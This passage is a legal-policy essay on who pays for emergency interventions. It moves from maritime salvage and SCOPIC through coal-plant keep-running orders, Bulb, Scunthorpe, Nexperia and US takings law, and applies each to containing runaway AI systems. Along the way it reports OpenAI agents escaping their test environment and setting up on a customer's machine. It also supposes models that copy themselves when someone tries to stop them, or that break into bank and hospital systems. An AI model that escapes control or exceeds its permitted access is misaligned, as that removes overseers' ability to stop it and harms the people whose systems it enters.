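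In the House of Lords case *Semco Salvage v. Lancer Navigation Co* (1997), Lord Mustill sided with the shipowner, holding that a fair rate covers the salvor's costs, including overheads and the cost of keeping equipment ready, but not profit. He reasoned that profit is not "incurred" in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the treaty provides for it separately, through the uplift. Semco's counsel pointed out that the treaty's preamble calls for "adequate incentives", but Lord Mustill thought a guarantee against loss was incentive enough, because salvage had previously been "a stark gamble". The Lords also held that the salvor can recover expenses for the whole operation, including any part of it after the threat to the environment ends.

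The ruling fits the wording well, but it was expensive to apply. To work out the cost of a tug that stood idle for half the year, accountants had to go through the salvor's books, including those for equipment it had not used. Bishop notes that the resulting figure was sometimes as high as a profitable commercial rate.

### A price list instead of an audit

The industry replaced the Article 14 formula by contract. Some insurers had fought claims under Article 14 to the end and then bargained down the final award. In 1999 salvors, shipowners and insurers agreed on the SCOPIC clause (Special Compensation P&I Club), which the parties can add to Lloyd's Open Form. Under Lloyd's' *SCOPIC 2020* (2020), the salvor can invoke the clause at any time by written notice, without proving any threat to the environment. From then on, it earns listed rates for people, tugs and equipment, plus its outside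 expenses and a standard bonus of 25 per cent, whether or not it succeeds. The shipowner must provide $3 million of security within two working days.

In the earlier example, if the bill at SCOPIC rates also came to $10 million, the bonus would raise it to $12.5 million and the shipowner would owe $8.5 million on top of the $4 million reward.

The SCOPIC clause includes a penalty to stop salvors from invoking it in every case. If a salvor invokes the clause and the ordinary reward exceeds the SCOPIC figure, the salvor loses 25 per cent of the difference. A reward of $20 million would exceed the SCOPIC figure by $7.5 million, so the salvor would lose about $1.9 million. The owner can also end SCOPIC payments on five days' notice, unless public authorities prevent the salvor from removing its equipment.

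By April 2011 salvors had invoked the SCOPIC clause in 255 of 1,085 Open Form cases, and Bishop counts only seven arbitrations about it. SCOPIC also pays for large operations. De la Rue and Anderson expected the bill for the container ship *Rena*, which hit a reef off New Zealand in 2011, to reach about $95 million. Article 14 still applies where the parties have not agreed to SCOPIC.

### Why salvors could not get paid for harm avoided

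Salvors still wanted a reward based on the environmental damage they prevented. The International Salvage Union's *Position Paper on the 1989 Salvage Convention* (2012) proposed a separate environmental award, which the shipowner would pay up to a limit based on the ship's tonnage. A tribunal would have considered how much damage the salvor had prevented and what that was worth. The union argued that SCOPIC pays the same whether a salvage succeeds or fails. It said its members salved ships carrying about a million tonnes of potential pollutants a year, but conceded that not all of those ships would have caused damage.

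Shipowners and their insurers opposed the idea. Cruise Industry News' *Environmental Salvage Challenged* (2012) reported that the shipowners' association was "deeply sceptical" and thought salvors already did well. De la Rue and Anderson argued that a tribunal pricing a spill that never happened would be close to guessing, since experts often need years to establish what an actual oil spill cost. They added that it was unclear whether the international oil spill funds would contribute, because the funds had generally refused to pay for salvage. They also knew of no modern case where financial risk had kept salvors away.

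A conference of maritime lawyers in Beijing in October 2012 supported only one of the union's proposed changes, a wider geographical definition of environmental damage, according to the Comité Maritime International's *CMI News Letter* (2012). Article 14 still has its 1989 wording.

The objection about measurement was stronger than the objection that no salvor had stayed away, since a company that has left the business can't refuse a job. The business has shrunk. Lloyd's recorded 178 new Open Form cases in 1990, and the union's members had 18 in 2025. But paying more for each rescue would do little about the shortage of ships that need rescuing.

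### When the rescuer is the state

Article 9 preserves a coastal state's right to protect itself from pollution and to give directions to salvors. Under Article 5, private salvors who work under a public authority's control keep their right to a reward. If the authority has a duty to carry out the rescue, its own country's law determines whether it can claim a reward too.

Two South African cases suggest when a port authority can earn a salvage reward. In the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa's *Transnet v The MV Cleopatra Dream* (2011), the national ports authority had used two tugs to save a ship in its own port, where no other public body could legally operate tugs. The court refused it a reward because it had only done its duty. According to Steamship Mutual, a P&I club, the court also saw no more than ordinary skill or courage in the rescue. But in an earlier case, the port authority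 earned about 3.2 million rand for helping the *Mbashi*, which was 3.5 miles outside Durban's breakwater, according to Lloyd's Law Reports' *The "Mbashi"* (2002) and the CMI Database. The judge did not accept that the tugs had gone out to perform the authority's statutory duty of clearing obstructions from the harbour area.

In Britain, by contrast, the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995* lets the Crown claim salvage much as a private rescuer can. Under the South African reasoning, a national cyber agency that disabled a runaway AI agent as part of its ordinary duties would earn no reward, but a security company it called in to help could still claim one.

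### Paying outsiders to contain an AI system

Under the ordinary salvage rules, Hugging Face would have earned nothing for stopping OpenAI's agents in July 2026. It succeeded and had no contract with OpenAI to do the work, as salvage requires, but it saved none of OpenAI's property because the models' weights were never in danger.

An outside firm or researcher would often have the same problem, because a dangerous model is both the property at risk and the source of the danger. If a firm has to delete the only copy, no property is left to value, so its reward is capped at zero. If the developer has a backup, the firm hasn't saved it, since the backup was never in danger. Article 13 would provide a reward only where other property survives, for example if a firm removed an AI agent from a hospital's network before the agent wiped the patient records. The hospital would then owe part of the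 reward, as innocent cargo owners do at sea, and would have to recover it from the company responsible.

Paying for the harm prevented would be even more speculative for AI than it was for oil. If a firm stops an agent that has just stolen the passwords of 40 banks, nobody can say how many of the banks it would have emptied. The record of AI incidents is short, so a tribunal would have little evidence on which to base an estimate.

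SCOPIC avoids both questions by paying for the work. An AI version could list hourly rates for engineers and computing time and add a fixed bonus. With a 25% bonus, a firm that spent $2 million at those rates would receive $2.5 million. Listed rates would also prevent arguments about cost, which are likely since experts' estimates of what OpenAI spent tracing its agents varied widely. But paying for failed attempts carries a danger that doesn't exist at sea, because a clumsy attempt to stop a model could prompt it to copy itself elsewhere. The scheme would therefore need a rule like Article 14's, which lets a tribunal cut a negligent salvor's payment.

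The company that controlled the dangerous copy should owe the money. In July, that would have been OpenAI. Under salvage law, the shipowner alone pays special compensation because its ship created the threat, and the people on the coast pay nothing. If a business downloaded GLM-5.2 and lost control of it, that business should pay, not Z.ai. But the operator may be broke or impossible to identify. A salvor can usually hold the ship until somebody pays, but nobody can hold a model that no longer exists. Large developers would therefore have to put up security in advance.

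### Staged rescues and uninvited helpers

Faking a rescue would be easier with AI than at sea, where it takes a ship and a crew willing to risk drowning. An employee of a security firm could talk a badly guarded agent into attacking a company, wait a day and then offer to help. Article 18 lets a tribunal reduce or refuse payment if the salvor's own fault made the rescue necessary or if it acted dishonestly, but this only helps if someone discovers the misconduct. An AI scheme could require claimants to hand over records of all their earlier contact with the model, and withhold the bonus until investigators had traced the cause. Paying by cost would also discourage fraud, since a fraudster would have to do a lot of real work to earn a modest margin. Paying a share of the harm prevented would instead give fraudsters more money for faking larger threats.

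Even an honest helper may commit a crime by carrying out a rescue. Article 19 covers only whether an uninvited salvor gets paid. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer intentionally without authorisation, and good intentions are not a general defence. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which includes correcting a flaw. But that policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop the computer's owner from suing, and shutting down somebody's running system is very different from research. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorised access a crime.

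The law has some reason to be strict. In 2003 an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers to remove another worm and install the missing security update. Its traffic disrupted the networks it was meant to help and took down the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants for hours. A stranger who deletes files from a hospital's server to stop an AI agent could do more harm. Some helpers don't need to break in. In 2017 the British researcher Marcus Hutchins halted the spread of the WannaCry ransomware by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran.

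Advance permission is better than a general right to intrude. De la Rue and Anderson describe an American rule that requires shipowners to sign contracts with salvors before any accident, with agreed rates and response times. A similar rule for AI could require large developers to name outside responders and authorise them to enter specified systems in an emergency. The responders would be paid under their contracts, consistent with Article 17, and would not need a salvage reward. To enter machines the developer does not own, they would still need consent from the owner or permission from a public authority with the power to grant it.

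Bug bounties already combine permission with payment. A company publishes rules for testing its systems and pays outsiders who report flaws, usually according to how serious the flaw is. OpenAI raised its top reward to $100,000 in March 2025. Bounties avoid having to value a rescue because they pay for weaknesses found before they cause an emergency. They can also be abused. In 2016 Uber used its bounty programme to pay $100,000 to two hackers who had stolen data on 57 million people, and a jury later convicted its security chief of covering up the breach. A bounty also normally gives permission to test only the sponsor's own systems. OpenAI's programme could not have authorised anyone to enter the Modal customer's machine that OpenAI's agents had made their base.

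## Who pays when a state takes control of a utility or other essential company?

Customers usually pay, often after taxpayers have advanced the money. An owner that obeys an order to keep a business running can normally ask to recover its costs, but the owner of a business that was already failing may get nothing when the state takes it over. Unlike the maritime rules, the law on utilities and other essential companies mostly deals with the danger that something useful will stop.

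A government can keep an essential service going by ordering the owner to carry on, which leaves the company's managers in charge. It can also take over the company in one of two ways. It can have a court appoint an administrator, who must maintain the service until somebody buys the business or takes on its customers, or ministers can take direct control of management, even if the company is still solvent.

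### An order to keep running: the Campbell coal plant

The J.H. Campbell plant in western Michigan has burned coal since 1962. Its main owner, Consumers Energy, agreed in a 2022 settlement to close it in 2025, and bought a gas plant as part of the replacement. On 23 May 2025, eight days before the closing date, US energy secretary Chris Wright used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the emergency power over electricity supply, to order the company to keep Campbell available for another 90 days. According to *The President and the Power Grid*, by the law professors Alexandra Klass and Dave Owen, the company had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices.

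The government justified its order on reliability grounds. *Order on Complaint* (2025), a decision by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity, sets out the evidence. The body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid had put the region at "elevated risk" of running short of reserves when demand was high or plants produced little. That forecast already accounted for Campbell's closure and the new gas plant. Michigan had also lost about 2,700 megawatts of coal capacity since 2020, almost twice Campbell's output. The government's argument deserves some weight, since a blackout in a heatwave can kill people and nobody can quickly reopen a plant whose staff have left.

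But the evidence covered a whole region and did not show that the region needed this plant. Jennifer Danis, whose institute filed a brief against the department, points out in The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* that almost all of the Midwest and all of New England had the same "elevated" rating that summer. By summer 2026, the rating for Campbell's region had fallen to "normal" in an assessment that did not count Campbell's output. The regional grid operator had also approved the plant's closure.

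Klass and Owen's main practical criticism is that such orders make planning pointless. Michigan's customers had paid for replacement power so they could stop paying for an old plant, under a plan meant to save them $600 million over about 20 years. If an energy secretary can cancel a plan like that in its final week, the next utility has less reason to make one. Klass and Owen also object that the department doesn't have to give notice, hear comments or weigh the cost before it acts.

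The department has since issued similar orders for coal plants in Washington state, Indiana, Colorado and Florida. The Florida order, issued in June 2026, cited growing demand, mainly from data centres. In their *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay*, Environmental Defense Fund, Florida Rising and Sierra Club object that Orlando's city utility, which owns the unit, had planned to keep it ready to restart if needed and had enough capacity without it until 2031. If that is right, the order added very little protection against power shortages.

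### The Campbell bill

The plant's reported net costs, meaning the cost of keeping it open minus its earnings from selling electricity, reached $80 million by October 2025. That was about $615,000 a day, according to a challenge by several environmental groups, the Public Interest Organizations. The figure reported in February 2026 was $135 million through the end of December. In May, Rives (2026) reported $180 million in *CMS Energy reports $180M in costs for coal plant under DOE emergency*. The latest figure is from November, when Walton (2026) reported in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that the owner had spent more than $300 million. That total may not subtract the plant's earnings, so it doesn't necessarily mean that losses grew faster.

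Section 202(c) provides for payments between private parties and does not require the federal government to pay any of these costs. If the companies affected by an order cannot agree on terms, the regulator may set "just and reasonable" terms, including any "compensation or reimbursement" that one company should pay another.

In August 2025 FERC approved the owner's proposal to share the net cost among utilities across the northern and central parts of the regional grid. These areas cover parts of 11 states, from Kentucky to Montana, according to Utility Dive. Each utility pays in proportion to the electricity its customers use and can normally pass the cost on to them. FERC refused to confine the cost to Michigan or extend it to the southern part of the grid.

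The reasoning is that the people an order protects should pay for it, and the department had declared an emergency across the northern and central regions. Michigan's utility regulator added that Michigan customers were already paying for the replacement plants. The rule is fair if the emergency is real, but if it isn't, customers in Montana are paying for a Michigan power station that nobody needed.

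The approval settled how to divide the costs, but not the total. In January 2026 the owner asked FERC to approve the costs of the first 90-day order. The amounts below come from Consumers Energy's *Cost Recovery Filing Pursuant to Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Fuel | 55.25 |
| Operations and maintenance | 11.49 |
| Property taxes, insurance, legal and other costs | 0.77 |
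| Depreciation | 31.47 |
| Return on the money invested in the plant | 20.67 |
| Total expenses | 119.65 |
| Minus revenue from selling electricity | 77.67 |
| Net claim | 41.98 |

The plant's revenue was about $10 million more than its fuel, staff and other running costs. The company claims a loss only because it also counts $52 million for depreciation and a return on investment. It can argue that a utility normally recovers both while a plant is in service. But the 2022 settlement already let it recover the plant's remaining book value after closure, so part of the claim may shift an old cost from Michigan's customers to the whole region.

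The accounting matters in disputes over the orders' cost. At a court hearing in May, the company's lawyer put the net cost so far at $43 million, according to Inside Climate News. The company's parent reported $180 million that month. The $43 million figure is close to the amount claimed for the first order alone.

### Who pays if the order was unlawful?

The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the first Campbell order on 11 September 2026. Judge Pillard wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity, and that the risk must require immediate action by the department rather than the states. States normally decide which power plants to build and close, so the court treated section 202(c) as a last resort. It held that "the mere possibility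 of an electricity supply shortfall" was not enough, according to the Climate Litigation Database's summary, *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*.

The plant has not closed. On 26 October the department asked the court to rehear the case, and West Virginia and 12 other states filed a brief in support. On 13 November the department issued a seventh order, which runs until 12 February 2027 (Planet Detroit, *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February*, 2026). The order cites winter storms (Dwyer, *New federal order keeping Michigan coal plant open cites winter storms*, 2026). A storm is closer than a forecast about later years to the sudden emergency the court had in mind, but 90-day orders that have continued for 18 months are hard to describe as temporary.

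Nobody has settled who pays for the period the court has ruled on. In *Court ruling spares Wisconsin ratepayers costs of keeping Michigan coal plant open*, Kiefer (2026) took the ruling to mean that Wisconsin's customers would avoid an estimated $117 million in costs over several years. Danis had written in July that customers across the Midwest would pay even if a court overturned the orders. Kiefer's headline was probably premature, because the court noted that separate cost-recovery proceedings were still pending at FERC.

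Neither answer is very satisfying. The company had to obey the order, so it would be harsh to refuse to reimburse it because the government acted unlawfully. But the customers had even less say, and the court has now held that the order that created their bill was unlawful. The department pays nothing in either case. The maritime rule in Article 232 would be better here, because the department would have to pay.

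### A court-appointed administrator: Bulb

Bulb was a British energy supplier with about 1.5 million household customers. In autumn 2021 wholesale gas prices rose far above what a price cap let it charge. When a small supplier fails, the regulator, Ofgem, normally moves its customers to another company almost at once. Bulb was too large for that, because any rival taking on its customers would have had to buy them a winter's worth of energy at the high wholesale prices.

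The government used the Energy Act 2011's special administration procedure for the first time with Bulb. The energy secretary, or Ofgem with the secretary's consent, can ask a court for a special administration order if a supplier cannot pay its debts or probably won't be able to. Unlike an ordinary administrator, who works mainly for the creditors, a special administrator must first keep the energy flowing, at the lowest cost that is reasonably practicable, until someone rescues the company or takes over its customers. The High Court appointed Bulb's administrators on 24 November 2021, and customers kept their supply and the credit on their accounts.

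Bulb could not have kept supplying its customers without public money. The administrators mostly bought energy at current prices instead of fixing prices in advance, so the cost rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That November, Britain's official budget forecaster estimated the total cost at £6.5 billion. Octopus Energy, a rival supplier, took over the customers in December, with government help to buy their energy for the winter.

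In March 2023 the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, reported that the government had advanced about £3 billion and expected to recover all but £246 million. Most of the money was to come from Octopus by September 2024. The estimated loss had dropped by more than 95 per cent in four months, mainly because gas prices fell. A government that keeps a company running also takes on its commercial risks, and it can't know at the outset how much they will cost.

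The law allows the government to recover any shortfall through charges on the energy industry, which end up on household bills. Customers of better-run suppliers can therefore pay for Bulb's failure. Bulb's shareholders lost their investment. Three large rivals, British Gas, E.ON and ScottishPower, argued that the support for Octopus was an unfair subsidy, but the High Court dismissed their case in March 2023.

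Special administration worked well for the customers, and it put a court and a professional administrator between ministers and the company's daily decisions. But its trigger is narrow, because a supplier that runs its network dangerously would not meet the insolvency test if it can still pay its bills.

### Direct control: Scunthorpe and Nexperia

Ministers sometimes want control of a company that no court has found insolvent. Britain and the Netherlands both took control of such companies from Chinese owners in 2025, in quite different ways.

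British Steel's plant at Scunthorpe has the UK's last two blast furnaces. Its owner, Jingye, said it was losing about £700,000 a day, and in March 2025 it announced plans to close them. In April ministers learned that Jingye had stopped buying enough raw materials. A blast furnace that goes cold may never run again, so a missed coal delivery could have made the closure permanent before negotiations ended. Parliament returned from its Easter break on Saturday 12 April and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day. Officials were at the plant that weekend, and the government paid for coal and iron ore to keep the furnaces running.

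Nexperia was a profitable Dutch chipmaker whose simple, cheap chips carmakers used in enormous numbers. The Dutch government feared that its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Nexperia's Chinese parent company Wingtech, was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before. Separately, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

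| | British Steel | Nexperia |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Steelmaking equipment in England has stopped or may stop, and the minister thinks the public interest requires it to continue | Essential goods might become unavailable in an emergency |
| Control taken | Orders to the company to keep running, with power for officials to take over if it disobeys | Power to block or reverse decisions about assets, technology and staff for up to a year |
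| Ownership | Jingye kept it | Wingtech kept it |
| Compensation | Ministers may set up a scheme but don't have to | The government announced none with the order |

At Scunthorpe, the state needed a budget as well as a legal power, because it needed the company to do things such as buy coal and pay suppliers. By autumn 2025 it had spent about £235 million. At the end of that year, Jingye still owned the plant and ministers were still looking for a permanent solution. Jingye could argue that the state had taken away its right to close a loss-making business, but it would have trouble showing that it had lost money, because the government was paying for raw materials and the plant had been losing £700,000 a day before the intervention.

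At Nexperia, the state mainly needed to stop the company from doing certain things. A veto costs the public almost nothing, and ordinary production could continue. But Nexperia sent most of the chips it made in Europe to a factory in China for packaging, and on 4 October China banned that factory from exporting them. The state's order was meant to protect the supply of chips but had helped to interrupt it. Within weeks carmakers were short of parts, and Honda cut production in North America.

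China relaxed the ban in November, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on the 19th. The separate court case continued, and in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation of the company and left Zhang suspended. The Dutch government may well have been right about Zhang, but it had taken control of only half of a supply chain. Carmakers in other countries bore much of the cost, though they had no part in the dispute.

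### A floor for compensation

When a state takes over a failing business, the owner tends to claim it was worth a lot, and the government tends to reply that it was worth nothing. Banking law has a clear way to settle this. After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain and the European Union gave public authorities the power to sell a failing bank or cancel some of its debts over a weekend, but no creditor may end up worse off than in an ordinary insolvency. The EU rule gives shareholders the same protection.

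An independent valuer works out afterwards what each group would have received in insolvency, ignoring any emergency help from the state. The compensation is the difference, if there is one:

Compensation = insolvency payout − actual payout, or zero if the result is negative

Suppose a bank owes its bondholders €100 million, and they would have recovered €40 million in insolvency. If the authority's rescue leaves them with €30 million, they receive €10 million in compensation. If it leaves them with €45 million, they receive no compensation, even though they have lost €55 million. In the EU, a fund financed by banks pays the compensation.

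The rule can be hard on investors. In June 2017 the EU's resolution board sold the Spanish bank Banco Popular to Santander for €1. Shareholders and some bondholders lost everything. The valuer, Deloitte, concluded that they would have received nothing in insolvency either, so in March 2020 the board refused to compensate them, a decision an EU court upheld in 2023. The board took nearly three years to decide, but by then customers had long been banking with Santander. A state can take control of a company before calculating compensation, as long as the method of calculation is already fixed.

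An AI law could borrow this method for a takeover, but insolvency would be the wrong comparison for a financially healthy developer. A better one would be the mildest measure that would have dealt with the danger, as in the maritime rules. Suppose a state runs a developer's hospital model for 60 days, earning $25 million and spending $40 million, which leaves the developer $15 million worse off. If the only safe alternative was a shutdown, the developer would have earned nothing and still had $10 million of fixed costs. The state would owe the $5 million difference.

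The developer would surely prefer a comparison with no intervention at all. If it would have made a profit of $20 million in that case, its loss is $35 million, seven times as much. The formula gives a measurable minimum only if the statute specifies which alternative to use. Otherwise, the parties would argue about the choice of comparison instead of the value of the company.

### Keeping an AI service running

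All of these regimes try to preserve a service, so they suit an AI model that hospitals or telephone networks depend on but are a poor fit for one that must be stopped at once. If an agent is breaking into other companies' computers, an administrator with a duty to maintain service would give it more time to do so. OpenAI's test models in July 2026 served no customers, so nobody had a reason to keep them running.

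The best use of a keep-running order might be against a developer that wants to retire a model. Suppose a developer plans to withdraw an old version that thousands of clinics rely on, and their software does not yet work with the new one. A government could order the developer to keep the old version available for 90 days and let it claim its net costs from the clinics, as FERC lets Campbell's owner claim from other utilities. If computing and staff cost $12 million and the clinics' ordinary fees brought in $9 million, the clinics would owe another $3 million. The Campbell claim suggests that a developer might also try to bill for other costs, such as a share of what it spent years earlier to train the model. It would have spent that money anyway, so the law should limit the claim to costs that the order caused.

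Takeovers are harder to adapt to AI. Special administration for AI would need a trigger based on danger, since a solvent developer can still lose control of a model. The administrator's priorities would also need to change so that containing the model comes before maintaining service. Otherwise, an administrator might feel legally bound to keep a model running in a hospital even if it was behaving suspiciously.

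Staff would be another problem. At Scunthorpe, the people who ran the furnaces wanted them to stay open and kept coming to work. A government that took over an AI company against its engineers' wishes might find that many of them resigned and that few outsiders could replace them within a week. As in the Dutch case, control of the developer would also not be enough to keep the service running if the data centre were in another country whose government objected.

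Ofgem's usual treatment of a small failed electricity supplier may be the most useful precedent. Another company takes over the supplier's customers, so their electricity continues without interruption. A government could similarly shut down a dangerous AI model at once and have another developer take over its essential customers, with the costs divided afterwards. This would work only if those customers had already tested a substitute, because different models' answers are not interchangeable in the way that different suppliers' electricity is. Without that testing, a hospital, for example, would have to go back to doing the work by hand.

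## Must a state compensate the owner of a system it shuts down?

In the United States, the government usually does not have to compensate the owner. The Fifth Amendment forbids it to take private property for public use "without just compensation", but courts rarely treat an order to stop doing something dangerous as a taking. An owner has a better claim if officials seized or destroyed property that was not itself the danger, though the result depends on the court. In Europe, a company can argue that a shutdown order without compensation placed too heavy a burden on it. Some foreign owners can also bring a claim under an investment treaty.

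To win compensation, an American owner must show that it had property the Constitution protects and that the government took it instead of merely restricting its use. The government can still avoid paying if the property was the source of the danger, or if officials had to act in a real emergency.

### Model weights as property

The nearest precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a U.S. Supreme Court case about pesticide data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on safety data that it had to submit to register its products, and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects a trade secret if state law treats it as property.

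A developer's unpublished weights should qualify as trade secrets, since they are valuable largely because competitors don't have them. Z.ai gave up any such claim to GLM-5.2's weights by letting everyone download them.

But Monsanto had a possible claim only for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when a statute guaranteed confidentiality. After 1978, companies had notice from the statute that the agency might use their data. Before 1972, the statute did not address the issue, but Monsanto should have expected a change because pesticides had long caused public concern. A company that trains a model after Congress passes a shutdown law would similarly struggle to argue that it did not expect an order.

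The ruling also protects secrecy better than use. Officials would destroy the secret if they gave a developer's weights to a competitor, but switching the model off would leave the secret intact, so the developer would have to show some other loss.

### Seized or only regulated

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a programme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, sometimes for nothing, to keep prices up. It held that this was a taking, just as if the government had taken their land. The Court rejected the government's argument that the growers had accepted the condition by choosing to sell raisins, because selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit from the state. If the government argued that an AI developer had accepted the risk of seizure by entering the market, the developer could make the same reply.

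*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) was about a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court ruled 6–3 that this was a taking because the state had given outsiders a right to enter, even though the farms lost little money. The Court made exceptions for entry out of public necessity and for reasonable safety inspections.

Owners are much less likely to be compensated when the state only restricts how they use their property. In *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), the city refused to allow a 55-storey tower above Grand Central Terminal, and the Court found no taking because the owner could still run the station profitably. Governments usually win such cases, in which courts weigh how much the owner lost, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

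A shutdown order normally falls under *Penn Central* because the company turns off its own machines. If officials enter the data centre and take the servers, the case looks more like *Horne*. The company's claim could therefore depend on whether its own staff or state officials disconnect the model, even if it loses the same revenue either way.

### Property that is itself the danger

Virginia once ordered landowners to cut down red cedars because the trees carried a fungus that ruined apple orchards. The fungus did not harm the cedars, and the owners had done nothing wrong. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the state could order the cedars destroyed to protect the orchards without paying the owners for the trees. The owners received only $100 towards the cost of cutting them down.

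A model that is breaking into other companies' computers is much like the cedars covered by Virginia's law, and the government would not need to prove an emergency. The argument is weaker if the model is only a tool that someone might misuse, as in the June 2026 directive against Anthropic. The government could still point out that Virginia's law covered trees that might carry the fungus.

### A real emergency

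During the Boston fire of November 1872, a crew stopped the fire from spreading by blowing up a building. A tenant, Charles Hall, lost goods worth $60,000 and a lease worth $10,000. In *Bowditch v. Boston* (1880), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the common law gives an owner no remedy when somebody destroys property out of necessity to stop a fire. A Massachusetts statute did offer compensation, but only if three fire engineers had jointly ordered the demolition of that particular building. The city's postmaster had made the decision himself, so Hall's estate got nothing. If an AI law paid owners only when officials followed the correct procedure, an owner would likewise get nothing when officials failed to follow it.

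*United States v. Caltex* (1952) extended the rule to war. On 31 December 1941, with Japanese troops entering Manila, the US Army demolished several companies' oil facilities. The Army paid for the fuel and vehicles it had used or destroyed, but the Court ruled 7–2 that the government owed nothing for the facilities.

The government has since tried to stretch this rule too far. In 2008 the US Forest Service fought a Californian wildfire by burning 1,782 acres of privately owned timber worth about $6.6 million. The owners alleged that the wildfire would never have reached their land, but a trial court dismissed their claim because it considered firefighting exempt. The Federal Circuit reinstated the claim in *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), ruling that the exemption requires an actual emergency, an imminent danger and a response that is "actually necessary". Only about 2 per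 cent of the surrounding national forest was on fire, and the judges asked why the Forest Service had not burned its own trees instead.

Planning ahead may also weaken the necessity defence. The Army Corps of Engineers ran two dams near Houston under a protocol that used all their storage to protect the city centre, even if private land flooded. When Hurricane Harvey flooded that land in 2017, the owners sued, and the Federal Circuit's *Ablan v. US* (2025) upheld the government's liability. Owners downstream, whose land flooded after the Corps released water, won a ruling on liability in April 2026, according to ELR's *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Controlled Reservoirs* (2026). A government that decides years in advance which data centres it would shut down in an emergency could therefore find it harder to plead necessity. It should still plan, but include compensation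 in its budget.

### Courts disagree about innocent owners

In 2015 police in Greenwood Village, Colorado, wrecked Leo Lech's house with explosives and an armoured vehicle to reach an armed shoplifting suspect who had broken in. Lech had no connection with the man. In *Lech v. Jackson* (2019), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that the Fifth Amendment did not require the city to compensate Lech because the police were enforcing criminal law, not taking property for public use.

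Vicki Baker of McKinney, Texas, eventually won compensation for damage police did to her house. In July 2020 an armed fugitive held a 15-year-old girl hostage there, and police used explosives and gas grenades to end the siege. Everyone agreed that the police had acted properly. A jury valued Baker's losses at $59,656.59, but in 2023 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Fifth Amendment does not require payment for destruction that was objectively necessary in an emergency. After the Supreme Court declined to hear her case, Baker sought the same amount under the Texas constitution, which also covers property "damaged, or destroyed". Nearly six years after the siege, the Fifth Circuit upheld the full award in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2026).

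The Supreme Court declined to hear three more cases on 19 October 2026. Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit exempts all property destroyed under the police power from compensation, while the Ninth exempts it only if the destruction was necessary. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, called it an "open question" whether either approach fits the Court's precedents. State courts differ too. The property-law blog post *SWAT takings* reports that Georgia's Supreme Court refused in September to give the state automatic immunity for damage done under the police power.

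This disagreement matters most when a state or city intervenes. Takings claims against the federal government for more than $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims and then to the Federal Circuit, where *TrinCo* applies. A business could therefore have a better claim if the FBI destroyed its servers than if the Indiana state police did, since Indiana is in the Seventh Circuit.

### Four AI cases

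The table applies these rulings to four interventions by the federal government.

| Intervention | Taken or only regulated? | Itself the danger? | Does necessity matter? | Likely payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to pause a model for two days | Regulated | Perhaps | No, the claim has already failed | None |
| Permanent deletion of the only copy of a model's weights | Probably taken | Probably | Yes, if safe storage was possible | Uncertain |
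| Forced removal of one capability | Usually regulated | Perhaps | Rarely | Usually none |
| Data centre shut down, with innocent tenants' servers destroyed | Servers taken, lost sales not | No | Yes | Perhaps for the servers |

The two-day pause is the easiest case. If the model earns $10 million a day, the developer loses $20 million, or about 0.5% of a year's revenue. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that even a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The developer would have a stronger claim if officials physically took over its machines for the two days. The government would then have to rely on danger or necessity as a defense.

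The outcome of a claim over deletion is much harder to predict. The developer would cite *TrinCo* and argue that officials could have kept an encrypted copy in a vault. The government would cite *Miller* and reply that it doesn't have to preserve a dangerous thing. The developer has the better argument if storage was safe, because stored weights can't harm anyone, whereas the cedars in *Miller* would have kept spreading fungus. But even a developer that wins may receive little, because compensation normally means market value, not what the owner spent, and few buyers would pay much for a model known to break out of its test environment.

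An order to remove a capability resembles the refusal to allow a tower above the station in *Penn Central*, where the Court considered the whole property and not just the airspace. A developer that can no longer sell hacking tools but still sells a general assistant would almost certainly lose a claim for compensation. A small security firm whose only product finds software flaws has a stronger case, since the order might leave it with nothing to sell.

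In the data centre, the tenants' software is harmless, so the government can't rely on *Miller* against them. If officials destroy the tenants' servers to stop a model that is running in the same building, the tenants are in Charles Hall's position, and the government would have to prove necessity. If officials only cut the power, the tenants will probably get no compensation for lost sales. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output, which caused a customer to lose a valuable contract. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract, not taken it. Most claims for customers' losses, such as those of a clinic that used a tenant's booking software, would fail for the same reason.

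### Burmah Oil and the law that reversed it

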